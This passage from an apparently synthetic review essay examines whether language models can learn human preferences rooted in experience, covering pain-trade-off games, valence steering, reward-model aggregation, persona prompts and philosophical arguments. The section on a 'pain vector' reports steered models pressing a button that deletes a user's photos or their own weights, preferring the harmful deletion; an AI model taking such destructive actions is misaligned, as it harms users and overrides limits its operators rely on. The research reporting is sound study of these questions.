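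### Trading points for pain

An earlier paper, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), tested models' choices without looking inside the models. Its experiment borrowed an idea from research on animals. Some animals put up with uncomfortable temperatures to get better food, which is some evidence that they weigh discomfort against pleasure.

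In the language-model version, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The goal is to get as many points as possible. In some rounds, the instructions add that picking 3 will bring a momentary feeling of pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10 or a description from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In others, they say that picking 2 will bring pleasure. The researchers ran each version of the instructions 50 times on nine models. When the instructions mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time.

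On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the three points when the pain was slight and gave up a point when it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain even when it was slight. GPT-4o also gave up a point for enough pleasure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

Some answers make little sense as attempts to avoid suffering. Command R+ avoided intense pain but went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs with "extremely intense" pain and in only 8% of runs with "excruciating" pain. These models seem to have reacted partly to particular words and not only to how bad the described pain was.

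The animals were also actually cold, whereas nothing happened to a model that picked 3. Keeling and colleagues concluded that some models have a detailed grasp of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate. They did not offer the game as a test of whether models can feel. This grasp is knowledge about people, and the models applied it to their own moves in the game, which doesn't show that they had anything to gain or lose.

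In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) examined Gemma-2-9B's internal activity as it played the same game. They could tell from its first two layers whether the instructions mentioned pain or pleasure. This result shows little, because the instructions contained one word or the other, and a program that only counted words could do much of the sorting. Their steering experiment is more informative. In later layers, adding the difference between the model's activity for pleasure and its activity for pain changed how strongly it favoured 2 over 3. The words therefore produce an internal state that can affect the choice, although that state still comes from reading about pain.

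### Choices that follow a hidden state

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to rule out the text's wording as the explanation for a model's preference. They told a model that it was visiting two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and had it write a few sentences about each visit. They then had the model process the finished text again, and added a positive or negative valence vector only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they stopped adding the vector and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

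The text was identical in every condition, so the model could not have been responding to more cheerful descriptions. Only the stored record of its earlier processing differed, which a language model uses as it produces each new word. This difference clearly affected the choice in five of the seven models, which favoured a zone more strongly when the steering there had been more positive.

The state seems to affect the model's choices by representing the zone as a nice place for anyone, rather than as a place where the model itself had felt good. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and the steering changed the model's predictions about what someone who had never been to either zone would choose by as much as it changed its own choices.

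The link between valence and choice was nearly absent in a model that had only been pretrained. It appeared mainly when developers trained the model to favour some replies over others, so it does not come from pretraining on text alone.

In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool to control its own steering. The model did not tend to switch on a positive state, but it regularly removed a negative one, and did so more often when the steering was stronger. It removed random vectors significantly less often. This resembles taking a painkiller more than anything in the points game does. However, the model had seen what it wrote under the steering. An assistant that noticed its answers turning gloomy might undo the change because gloomy answers are bad work, rather than because it minded the state.

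### What a feeling would have to do

Williams argues that several states could be mistaken for valence. A chess player can judge that her position is getting worse without feeling bad about it. An actor can keep track of his character's pain without being in pain. Someone can conclude that she is in a bad mood because her girlfriend says so, which is different from feeling it. A state inside a model that tracks good and bad things and influences what the model does could be any of these rather than valence.

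To tell them apart, Williams looks at what pleasant and unpleasant states do in people and animals. These states make a creature seek more or less of whatever is happening to it. They also lead it to act on the feeling itself, as when a person takes a painkiller without treating the injury. Bad moods change how people and animals interpret unclear situations. For example, if an animal has learned that one signal means food and another means punishment, it is more likely to treat a signal halfway between them as the bad one when it is in a bad state. Williams found that the main studies he reviewed, including the one by Sofroniew and colleagues, had not tested most of these effects.

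In one of those studies, Ren and colleagues let models end conversations. Models were more likely to end the kinds of conversation that they rated as making them less happy. Williams points out that a model may simply have learned which topics are inappropriate. It would then end conversations about those topics and call them unpleasant even if it had no bad feelings.

He also thinks a pain must in some sense be the creature's own. Claude uses the same vectors for everyone's emotions, so they do not obviously meet this condition. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a better candidate in *The Pain Axis*. They extracted a pain vector from each of 25 models by comparing sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain with sentences about fear, anger and other states. This vector became active when someone directed harm at the model, but not when a user described their own suffering.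 The vectors for fear and negative emotion did the opposite.

The pain vector's effects on behaviour look less like the effects of pain. Qwen models almost never press a button that deletes a user's photos or the model's own weights, the numbers that make it up. With the pain vector added, some pressed it in most trials, even when they were promised nothing in return. Given a choice between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, the 32-billion-parameter model picked the harmful one 94% of the time. A person in pain might press any button that promised relief, but would have no reason to prefer the one that did damage. Tagliabue and colleagues think the vector mostly disrupts the model's avoidance of harm. The vector also made models write about being worthless and having failed, so they may have been acting as a self-destructive character would.

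Williams concludes that nobody has yet shown that language models have states that work like valence, though he does not rule it out. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, think models already have states resembling welfare that influence their behaviour. In each case, they propose checking whether different measures of the state agree, whether it predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and whether a model trained to have more or less of it still differs from the original when both receive the same conversation. These are sensible tests of whether a model has a stable state that influences its behaviour. However, a model could pass all of them without feeling anything, and they do not settle whether being influenced in this way would amount to caring.

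## What choices and ratings add to written descriptions

A model's information about people's likes and dislikes comes from data that people produced, whatever states the model may have of its own. Suppose the patient in the opening example has an attack of vertigo. She notices only part of what is happening to her, remembers less of it, and can put only some of that into words. Later she may choose between two drugs, or between two chatbot replies about drugs. The model receives her words and choices, and some information about the attack is lost at each step before that.

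### What people leave out

People seldom write down what their readers already know, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", which led earlier language models to treat murder as the more likely activity.

Larger models can overcome some of this reporting bias. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", presumably because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked text-only models for the colours of 198 objects that have a single typical colour, such as carrots. Picking the colour word that most often comes before the object's name in the books gives the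 right answer 44% of the time, and the small models they used for comparison did no better. The largest version of GPT-3, given five examples, got 82% right. It learned the colours from text, possibly from longer passages that the phrase counts missed.

Kamath and colleagues found other omissions harder to overcome. They studied models trained on pictures with captions, which rarely mention where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before and after. On questions about these details, open models scored 54 points below people on average. Larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem, but asking annotators for the missing details helped. They suggest colour is easier because it looks much the same on different things, such as black shoes and a black horse, whereas the moment before a match looks nothing like the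 moment before an exam.

Models can probably learn about some sensations from written descriptions, but not others. Sweetness in pineapple is enough like sweetness in cake for a model to learn about one from the other. But people often don't mention what is absent. Nobody captions a photo of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots", and few people who take a drug write that it didn't make them dizzy. A model that read only patient forums would therefore overestimate how often the drug causes dizziness. Clinical trials avoid this error by asking everyone who took the drug.

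Some sensations are also hard to put into words. Patients use "dizzy" to mean spinning, faintness or unsteadiness. According to *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), earlier language models represented physical features differently depending on how much people talk about them. But people don't need words to make a choice. A patient who can't say what was wrong with a drug can still refuse to take it again, and her refusal adds information that written descriptions lack.

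### What people remember and what they choose

A choice can be a poor record of an experience too. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast, but he forgets by the next morning, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

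People with normal memories make a milder version of this mistake. In one study, colonoscopy patients rated their discomfort every minute and later rated the whole procedure. The later rating correlated strongly (0.67) with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and at the end, but it had almost no correlation (0.03) with the length of the procedure, which varied widely.

Suppose the patient has two attacks of vertigo. Hour by hour, she would rate one as 4, 8 and 8 out of 10 for unpleasantness, and the other as 4, 8, 8 and 3. The longer attack has an extra bad hour, so its total is 23 instead of 20. But the average of the worst hour and the last is 8 for the shorter attack and 5.5 for the longer, and she will probably remember the longer one as milder. Researchers confirmed this effect with 682 colonoscopy patients. In half of the patients, they left the instrument in place for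 about an extra minute, which was only mildly uncomfortable, and those patients remembered the procedure as less bad.

This loss matters less for predicting choices that people make from memory. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who choose which of several episodes to repeat generally pick the one they remember as best. The patient in the opening example also chose from memory. To predict her choice, a model needs to know how people remember vertigo, and written accounts mostly record those memories. She and the model might both be wrong about how much she suffered during the attack.

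The loss matters more if the aim is to spare people suffering. A model that had learned only from choices might recommend the four-hour attack. The patient would probably not welcome this advice, since people agree that duration matters when someone points it out. To give better advice, the model would need reports that people made during the experience, which are rare in ordinary text.

Other people can supply some of these reports. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute instead of the patient. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patient's own later rating. The observer didn't feel the pain, but could watch the patient and had presumably been in pain before.

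### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually collect choices by showing raters two replies to the same request. In training on human feedback, a program called a reward model learns to score replies, and developers then adjust the language model to write replies that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it. Spangher and colleagues' results for jokes and stories are an example.

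To get from choices to scores, developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater choosing reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2.2, the chance is 90%. Training finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, so if raters pick A in 90% of comparisons, A's score ends up 2.2 higher.

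The trouble starts when raters have different tastes. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot which fruit to try, and reply A recommends durian while reply B recommends pineapple. Half the raters love durian and choose A 90% of the time. The other half hate it and choose B 90% of the time. On their own, the durian lovers' choices would put A ahead by 2.2, and the durian haters' choices would put it behind by 2.2. But the reward model learns from all the choices together, and in these A wins half the time:

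0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The fitted difference is therefore zero, as it should be for raters who are indifferent between the two replies, even though each of these raters prefers one. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers take a majority vote before training, which makes a 51 to 49 split look unanimous.

With more replies to choose from, pooling people's choices favours bland replies. Suppose reply C says to try whatever is in season, and reply D is a rambling history of fruit. Durian lovers rank the replies A, C, D, B, and durian haters rank them B, C, D, A. If everyone always chooses by their ranking, C beats D every time and beats A and B half the time, so it wins two-thirds of its comparisons on average. A and B each win half of theirs. Given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, the formula ranks replies by this average, a voting rule known as the Borda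 count. C therefore gets the highest score, although nobody ranks it first. Many experience-based preferences divide people as durian does, and this way of learning preserves them poorly.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace this problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives. Here the hidden context is whether the rater likes durian. A reward model using the same formula could learn both preferences if it also received this information. The paper's more modest remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each reply. The range would be wide for durian and narrow for fruit in season, so developers could see that raters disagree about durian, but not which raters like it.

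Pooled choices can also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose four out of five patients would be better off by 1 point each with the drug that causes vertigo, and the fifth would be worse off by 20 points. The four would choose that drug, which puts it 1.4 ahead by the formula, but its average effect is a loss of 3.2 points per patient. If the patients rated each drug instead, a model fitted to their ratings in the standard way would learn this average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. The average is meaningful only if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Paul raised the same difficulty about adding up a person's present and future ratings.

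Raters also usually judge text about an experience without having the experience. If one reply recommends ginger for seasickness and another recommends watching the horizon, a rater picks the one that is clearer, kinder or more convincing. She doesn't try either remedy and may never have been at sea, so her choice is mostly evidence of what people like to read. When she reads a joke or a story, however, she has the experience she is judging. Human feedback should therefore teach a model more about humour than about seasickness.

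### Telling a model who it is

If a reward model has no information about whose tastes it is learning, an obvious remedy is to describe the person. A persona prompt does this by telling a model to answer as, say, someone with low vision. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, October 2026) compares the answers of such personas with those of real people. The main models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, all of which can process images. Chen also compared most of the personas with simple rules that used only the facts in the prompt, to test whether the model added anything to those facts.

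One set of personas described 56 real people with low vision. Each prompt gave the smallest letters the person could identify on an eye chart, their sensitivity to contrast, and their diagnosis. The model was asked to copy out sentences in ever smaller print and stop where that person would have stopped. The image was always legible, and the prompt stated the print size. The leading models mostly stopped at the letter size in the prompt, so they predicted reading limits no better than copying that number would. People with damage to the centre of the retina often need larger print for sentences than for single letters, but the models did not allow for this. A simple statistical formula using the same three facts could partly identify who read worse than their letter size suggested, with a correlation of 0.38. No model's correlation exceeded 0.20, and none was clearly above zero.

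In a test of colour blindness, the models had to put 15 coloured caps in order of hue. The textbook order for each type of colour blindness scored 60 out of 60. When given colour-blind personas, Opus scored 44, Gemini 37 and Sol 13. Opus and Gemini usually gave the order typical of green-blind people, even when the persona was red-blind. When Chen removed the persona and changed the colours to match what people with each type see, the models scored between 54 and 59.

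Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in older models in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods for Color Vision*. All six models could explain colour blindness and the Ishihara test, in which coloured dots hide a number. But when told they were red-blind or green-blind, none scored above 24% at giving the number such a person sees. GPT-4o read 90% of the test plates correctly as a person with normal vision but only 71% as a blue-blind person, although blue-blind people read these plates normally.

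In Chen's clearest test, 14 models had to name the object in a photo. They saw either a blurred photo or a clear one with a persona whose eyesight was equally blurry. Describing the blur had no effect on any model's accuracy. At the worst eyesight described, people do no better than chance, but the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects. Blurring the photo lowered every model's accuracy, and in seven models, including the three leading ones, the drop was as large as in people.

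The leading models nevertheless predicted most of blur's effect on people. When Chen asked them to estimate how accurately people with each level of eyesight would name the objects, the drop in accuracy they estimated was 80% (Gemini), 82% (Sol) and 98% (Opus) of the actual drop. Similarly, for visual illusions, the models' own answers showed 1% to 20% of the human effect, while their estimates of people's answers showed 65% to 85%.

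The written descriptions contained information that the models failed to use. The textbook order and the statistical formula had only the description to go on, and both did better than the personas. Changing what a model saw made it answer like the people concerned, and a description did not. But because the description was informative, this supports premise 4, that to learn a preference one must know what it depends on, less than its defenders might think. A sighted actor would also have trouble with the blur test. If he were shown a clear photo of a dog and told to answer as someone nearly blind, he would recognise the dog and have to decide whether to get it wrong. Chen's results are a strong reason not to use these personas in place of people, but only weak evidence that models haven't learned how low vision affects people.

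The estimates describe a group, so they don't show how individuals differ, and they were less accurate for single photos than for whole levels of blur. The blur test also had only four human observers.

### A person's own choices

Chen's subtitle tests come closest to measuring preferences. Researchers had earlier recorded which subtitles various groups of viewers liked. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, but only 14 of 27 hearing English viewers did. Every persona preferred two lines, so the difference of 48 percentage points between the groups disappeared. The leading models also preferred two lines without a persona, so their default matched the deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers but only about half of the hearing English viewers. Seven of the comparisons that Chen considered fair showed a clear difference between groups of viewers, and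 no persona reproduced any of those differences.

In another task, viewers chose between two line breaks for each of 30 subtitles, one that kept a phrase together and one that split it. Individual viewers kept the phrase together in anywhere from 23% to 100% of trials. Giving a model the viewer's language, age, gender, level of English and hearing changed how often its choices matched that viewer's by at most 0.2 percentage points, partly because those facts did not predict individual viewers' choices.

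Chen then showed the models ten of a viewer's own choices and had them predict the other 20. They were right 72% to 76% of the time, about as often as a simple statistical predictor given the same ten choices (74%). The models did as well without the persona, and worse with the persona alone. Always keeping the phrase together would match people about 72% of the time, so the improvement was small. But Gemini's and Opus's predictions now varied from viewer to viewer as much as people's choices did. Neither model needed an explanation of why a viewer liked a particular break, which the viewer might not have been able to give.

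### Groups described from outside

Personas may go wrong partly because text seldom identifies its author. A blind woman who posts about immigration probably doesn't mention that she is blind, and many texts that mention blindness are by sighted people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested how this affects personas by putting open questions to 3,200 people and four models from 2023, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

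One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. For people with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 discussed immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border. Many blind people can't see them, but dwelling on this seems more like a sighted person's idea of what would matter to a blind person. A model that learned about vertigo mainly from people who had never had it could make a similar mistake.

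The models also made groups look too uniform. When Wang and colleagues sorted answers into five positions, 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three. They attributed this to training that rewards the most likely continuation, and expected newer models to have the same problem.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) show that the problem persists but that more information about each person reduces it. In the latest version of the study, an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. Claude Opus 5.5 then answered a standard social survey as each person would, using different amounts of information about them.

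| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts were barely better than guessing the most common answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistent people were in their own answers. They also increased the spread of the predicted answers to 87% of the real spread, from 70% with demographic facts alone.

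A model needs little of an interview to predict the person's survey answers. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The transcripts stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten, so the model often had to work out the answer. For example, it might infer that a full-time student has no supervisor at work.

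The survey mainly covers matters such as politics, religion and family, so the study provides little direct evidence about tastes and sensations. But in games with real money, where each person decided how much to share with or entrust to others, neither interviews nor surveys made the predictions more accurate. The imitations stayed closer to what someone maximising earnings would do. What people say about themselves in two hours apparently predicts their later answers better than their actions.

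### Life satisfaction and patients' wishes

Predicting how satisfied people are with their lives is closer to predicting experience. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries, such as their income, health and marital status. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all much weaker than current ones. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points on a ten-point scale. Regression, a standard statistical method, was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers in the same survey.

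The models predicted life satisfaction worst for the least satisfied people, and they made countries look too similar. After the researchers allowed for income, health and other personal facts, life satisfaction varied between countries by about three points, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. The models underestimated how much income and a sense of freedom matter, and overestimated the harm done by unemployment and poor health. Healthy people also overestimate the harm from illness, and the models may have picked up the mistake from them.

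Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models rely on similar wording without understanding the concepts. To test this, they gave the models invented research findings, for example that people who hear unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less so. Three of the four models then gave intermediate predictions for descriptions that fell between the two. This shows that models generalise from similar descriptions, but it is weak evidence that they don't understand the concepts, because a person who had only the invented findings to use would probably do the same.

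When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative to choose the treatment the patient would have wanted. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), such stand-ins are rarely right more than 68% of the time, even when they are close relatives. These relatives have felt pain, nausea and fear themselves, so having had similar experiences does not guarantee good predictions. If a model did equally badly, its lack of experience would not be the obvious explanation.

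Predicting patients' wishes from medical records is also difficult because the hospital staff who write the records often leave out what patients from marginalised groups want. Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects mistrust of medicine as well as different wishes. A model cannot distinguish between these reasons if its data show only whether a patient has an order.

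A brief statement of a patient's values helps with some medical decisions but not with many others. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), which tests how four models respond to patients' stated wishes, one patient says that "quality of life matters more than length of life". A doctor could use this to decide against a harsh treatment, but not to choose between a day of nausea and a day of vertigo. Knowing which of several past side effects the patient had been willing to put up with would help her more with that choice.

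### Recording why people want things

Some researchers think the remedy is to collect better information about why people choose as they do. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a list of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. For example, someone who keeps choosing to scroll through videos until three in the morning may be acting out of addiction rather than because they value scrolling. A preference ranking also omits people's reasons, so it doesn't show how to extend their choices to new cases. Plain text can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think it has too little structure to show what counts as a value or how one value affects another.

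They propose "thick models of value", which would record what a person's values are, what justifies them and how they fit together. One of their methods uses a language model to interview people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People describe what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, for example whether it is kind or supportive, whereas a preference survey might record only which outcome they favour. People who disagree about abortion may agree about many of these considerations.

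Reasons of this kind would often be useful for predicting experience-based preferences. If a model knows that the patient avoids vertigo because she can't pick up her grandson during an attack, it can predict that she would mind an attack less while he is away. But Edelman and colleagues want thick models to separate values from other signals, including tastes. They would presumably class a love of durian with passing fads, and they might do the same with the patient's dislike of the spinning itself, apart from what it stops her doing. Their approach is better suited to preferences that people can justify than to those that rest only on how something feels. They also say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

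Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, agree that preferences are a poor substitute for values. They reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "value" and rely on preferences instead. They also cite a more radical critic, Marcus Arvan, who argues that reliable alignment is impossible because any finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many patterns of behaviour. A model that has matched people's values so far may be following a pattern that later departs from them. This objection would apply to thick models as much as to preference rankings, and it also applies to people's predictions of each other. The traveller's friend has seen her eat only a finite number of meals, yet he can predict fairly well what she will order. Arvan's argument is a good reason to doubt guarantees, but it doesn't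 show that predictions will usually be wrong.

Smart and colleagues also point out that researchers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. This may lose little when the task is checking spelling or arithmetic. But when a person rates a joke, her rating depends on whether it made her laugh, so it can add new information. If premise 3 is true and models have no such experiences, a model rating the joke can only apply what it has already learned about what people find funny.

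## Whether learning a value requires being able to feel it

A defender of premise 4 (that to learn a preference one must know what it depends on) could argue that even perfect prediction leaves out something that matters. On this view, a model that could predict exactly which jokes would make each reader laugh would still have missed the point of the jokes, because it had never found anything funny. Philosophers have made similar arguments about beauty, right and wrong, and values in general.

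### Judging a painting one has not seen

Richard Wollheim, a British philosopher of art, held that nobody can judge a thing's aesthetic value without first-hand experience of it, and that people can pass such judgements on to one another only "within very narrow limits". He called this the acquaintance principle. Robson and Wallbank (2024), in *Aesthetic Testimony*, trace the idea to Kant, who wrote in 1790 that if a man does not find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it will not make him agree. One could use the principle against a text-trained model as follows:

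1. To judge that a painting is beautiful or harrowing, one must have seen it, or at least a good reproduction.
2. To understand why people value a painting, one must be able to judge it for oneself.
3. A text-trained model has seen no paintings.
4. So it cannot understand why people value them, however well it predicts which ones they will hang on their walls.

The way people talk gives the first step some support. Anyone can say that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal without having been there. But "*Guernica* is harrowing" sounds odd from someone who has never seen Picasso's painting, and it sounds even odder if they add "but I haven't seen it".

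Whether the first step is true depends on what a judgement is. Some philosophers take it to be a state of appreciation, such as being moved by the painting. Nobody thinks a person can get that just from being told the painting is good, so on this reading the first step is true almost by definition. Others take it to be a belief, which makes the step much harder to defend. People believe on others' word that a lost play was a masterpiece or that a distant valley is beautiful, and they pay to see films because critics praise them.

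Some philosophers accept that people can learn about a work's value from testimony but still object to relying on it. C. Thi Nguyen thinks that what people mainly value in art is working out their judgements for themselves. He compares a person who adopts a critic's verdict to a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line, reaching the right place but missing the point of the race. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* defends a version of the principle that applies to "adequate" aesthetic judgements, which leaves room for less adequate ones based on testimony.

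Malcolm Budd points out that one can understand the claim that a thing is green without having seen its particular shade, and he thinks the same is true of beauty. This argument applies better to people than to models, because a person who has never seen a particular painting has still found other things beautiful. But a learner can gain knowledge through a word it only partly understands. Faulkner uses the example of a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis affects joints. When his doctor tells him that the arthritis is in his ankle, he comes to know this, although he doesn't fully understand what arthritis is. A model might similarly know that *Guernica* is harrowing without fully understanding what "harrowing" means.

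The second step is doubtful too, since people often understand tastes they don't share. Imagine a librarian who can't bear crime novels. After twenty years at the desk, she knows which one a particular reader will finish in a night, and she can explain that he likes a fair chance of guessing the murderer. When a new author withholds a vital clue, she knows he will be annoyed. She seems to understand his taste even though the books bore her. But she has enjoyed other books, so her example shows that someone can understand a preference without liking its object, not that someone who had never liked anything could do so.

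### Feeling pain and understanding harm

Wollheim exempted moral knowledge from his principle. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that morality also depends on feeling, though not on having felt everything one makes judgements about. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the vulnerable without feeling any sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, and that neither can be a moral agent:

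1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is like.
2. To act for moral reasons, one must understand what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz writes that for an AI that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason.

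Véliz thinks it is enough to have a sense of what pleasure and pain are like, so someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. This is a much weaker requirement than premise 2, and a doctor who has never had vertigo would easily meet it. Whether people born unable to feel physical pain meet it depends on what Véliz means by pain. If she means physical pain, they are good evidence against her first step, because they judge written descriptions of injuries as well as anyone. If grief and fear also count, these people meet the requirement, but it is then hard to test, because nobody knows of a person who has never felt bad in any way.

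Psychopaths lack some moral feelings, such as guilt and sympathy. They can say what other people consider right and wrong, and some are very intelligent. Véliz cites them as evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency, and she agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents. But psychopaths feel pain, so a lack of experience with pain can't easily explain what is wrong with them. Véliz answers that the capacity to feel is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She also cites evidence that the more pain psychopaths can tolerate, the more callous they tend to be.

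That correlation is weak support, since a person can know what pain is like and not care when others feel it. A cruel person even needs to know what hurts. Psychopaths seem mainly to lack concern for others, and without it they don't share other people's wish that nobody should suffer. This suggests that feeling matters more for sharing a value than for understanding it.

A critic might say that an algorithm is a moral agent if it behaves as one should. Véliz replies that algorithms only follow stand-ins for morality. For example, a programmer might tell an algorithm never to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the algorithm would go wrong again in the next unforeseen situation. This is a good criticism of hand-written rules, but it applies less well to language models, which have learned from many discussions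 of crying children and vaccines and don't need anyone to write the exception. Véliz also replies that if people blame algorithms for harm, the companies that build and use them will escape responsibility. That is a good reason not to blame algorithms, but it has no bearing on whether they understand harm.

### Learning right and wrong from other people

A model that learns about morality from text is in some ways like a person who takes moral beliefs from others. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses several reasons why taking moral beliefs from others might be a mistake, including that people should use their own moral understanding instead. In *In defense of moral testimony*, Sliwa (2012) describes a case that seems to support Hills. Sam sees a child drowning in a lake but doesn't want to ruin his expensive suit, so he phones a friend to ask what to do. The friend tells him to save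 the child, and he does.

Sam's behaviour is disturbing, but Sliwa thinks the problem in such cases is the person's moral ignorance or motives, not that he took someone's word. Moral advice seems fine in ordinary cases. For example, an engaged couple might ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. The friend has no money at stake and may judge fairness better.

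Sliwa also thinks that experience makes people better at some moral judgements, much as doctors get better at reading X-rays with practice. A student from a minority group may be better than her white classmates at telling whether a joke is racist or merely tasteless. Her classmates would do well to rely on her judgement, and they may get better at telling the difference themselves. So she can pass on much of what her experience taught her.

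Hills takes moral understanding to consist of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. None of these obviously requires feeling anything. Sliwa later objected, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that this account can't explain why first-hand experience is important to moral understanding.

In *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Vanello (2025) points out that a historian's knowledge of the Holocaust, however thorough, can't simply replace a survivor's testimony. Survivors know what it is like to make sense of their own lives as people to whom this was done, and Vanello thinks that causing this kind of pain is part of what made the Holocaust evil. The philosopher Lidal Dror, by contrast, argues that oppression is wrong largely because of objective facts, such as unequal treatment, which people can learn without having been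 oppressed.

The two views are compatible if Dror is right about most of what makes oppression wrong and Vanello is right about the rest. Vanello also values survivors as teachers and thinks other people have a duty to learn from them, which would make little sense if survivors could teach nothing about what they went through. A reader who has never suffered a great wrong can use memories of smaller wrongs to imagine it. A text-trained model can't do this if premise 3 is true and the model has had no such experiences. Vanello's argument is therefore a better reason than Véliz's to think that the model would miss part of what victims understand.

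### Values that come from staying alive

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starts from the fact that living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die. Natural selection has therefore given them ways to tell good from bad before it is too late. For example, an animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without waiting to find out whether it is poisonous. Heylighen thinks all human values grew out of mechanisms like this, and that feelings depend on having a body that needs constant upkeep.

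A language model has no such needs. If the power fails, it stops until the data centre's staff restart it. Heylighen concludes that current models have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", and that they feel nothing. He doesn't think a robot body would change this. A body might connect a model's words to the world, but it would be made of hard, inert parts and need only electricity.

Heylighen thinks models absorb human values from text and can imitate people's value judgements "with remarkable fidelity". A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not write "OK", because the values of the people who wrote its training text affect which words are likely to come next. So on his account, a model doesn't need inherent values to predict people's value judgements. Inherent values are not enough for understanding preferences either. A bacterium that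 swims towards food and away from poison has inherent values in his sense, but it doesn't understand anyone's preferences.

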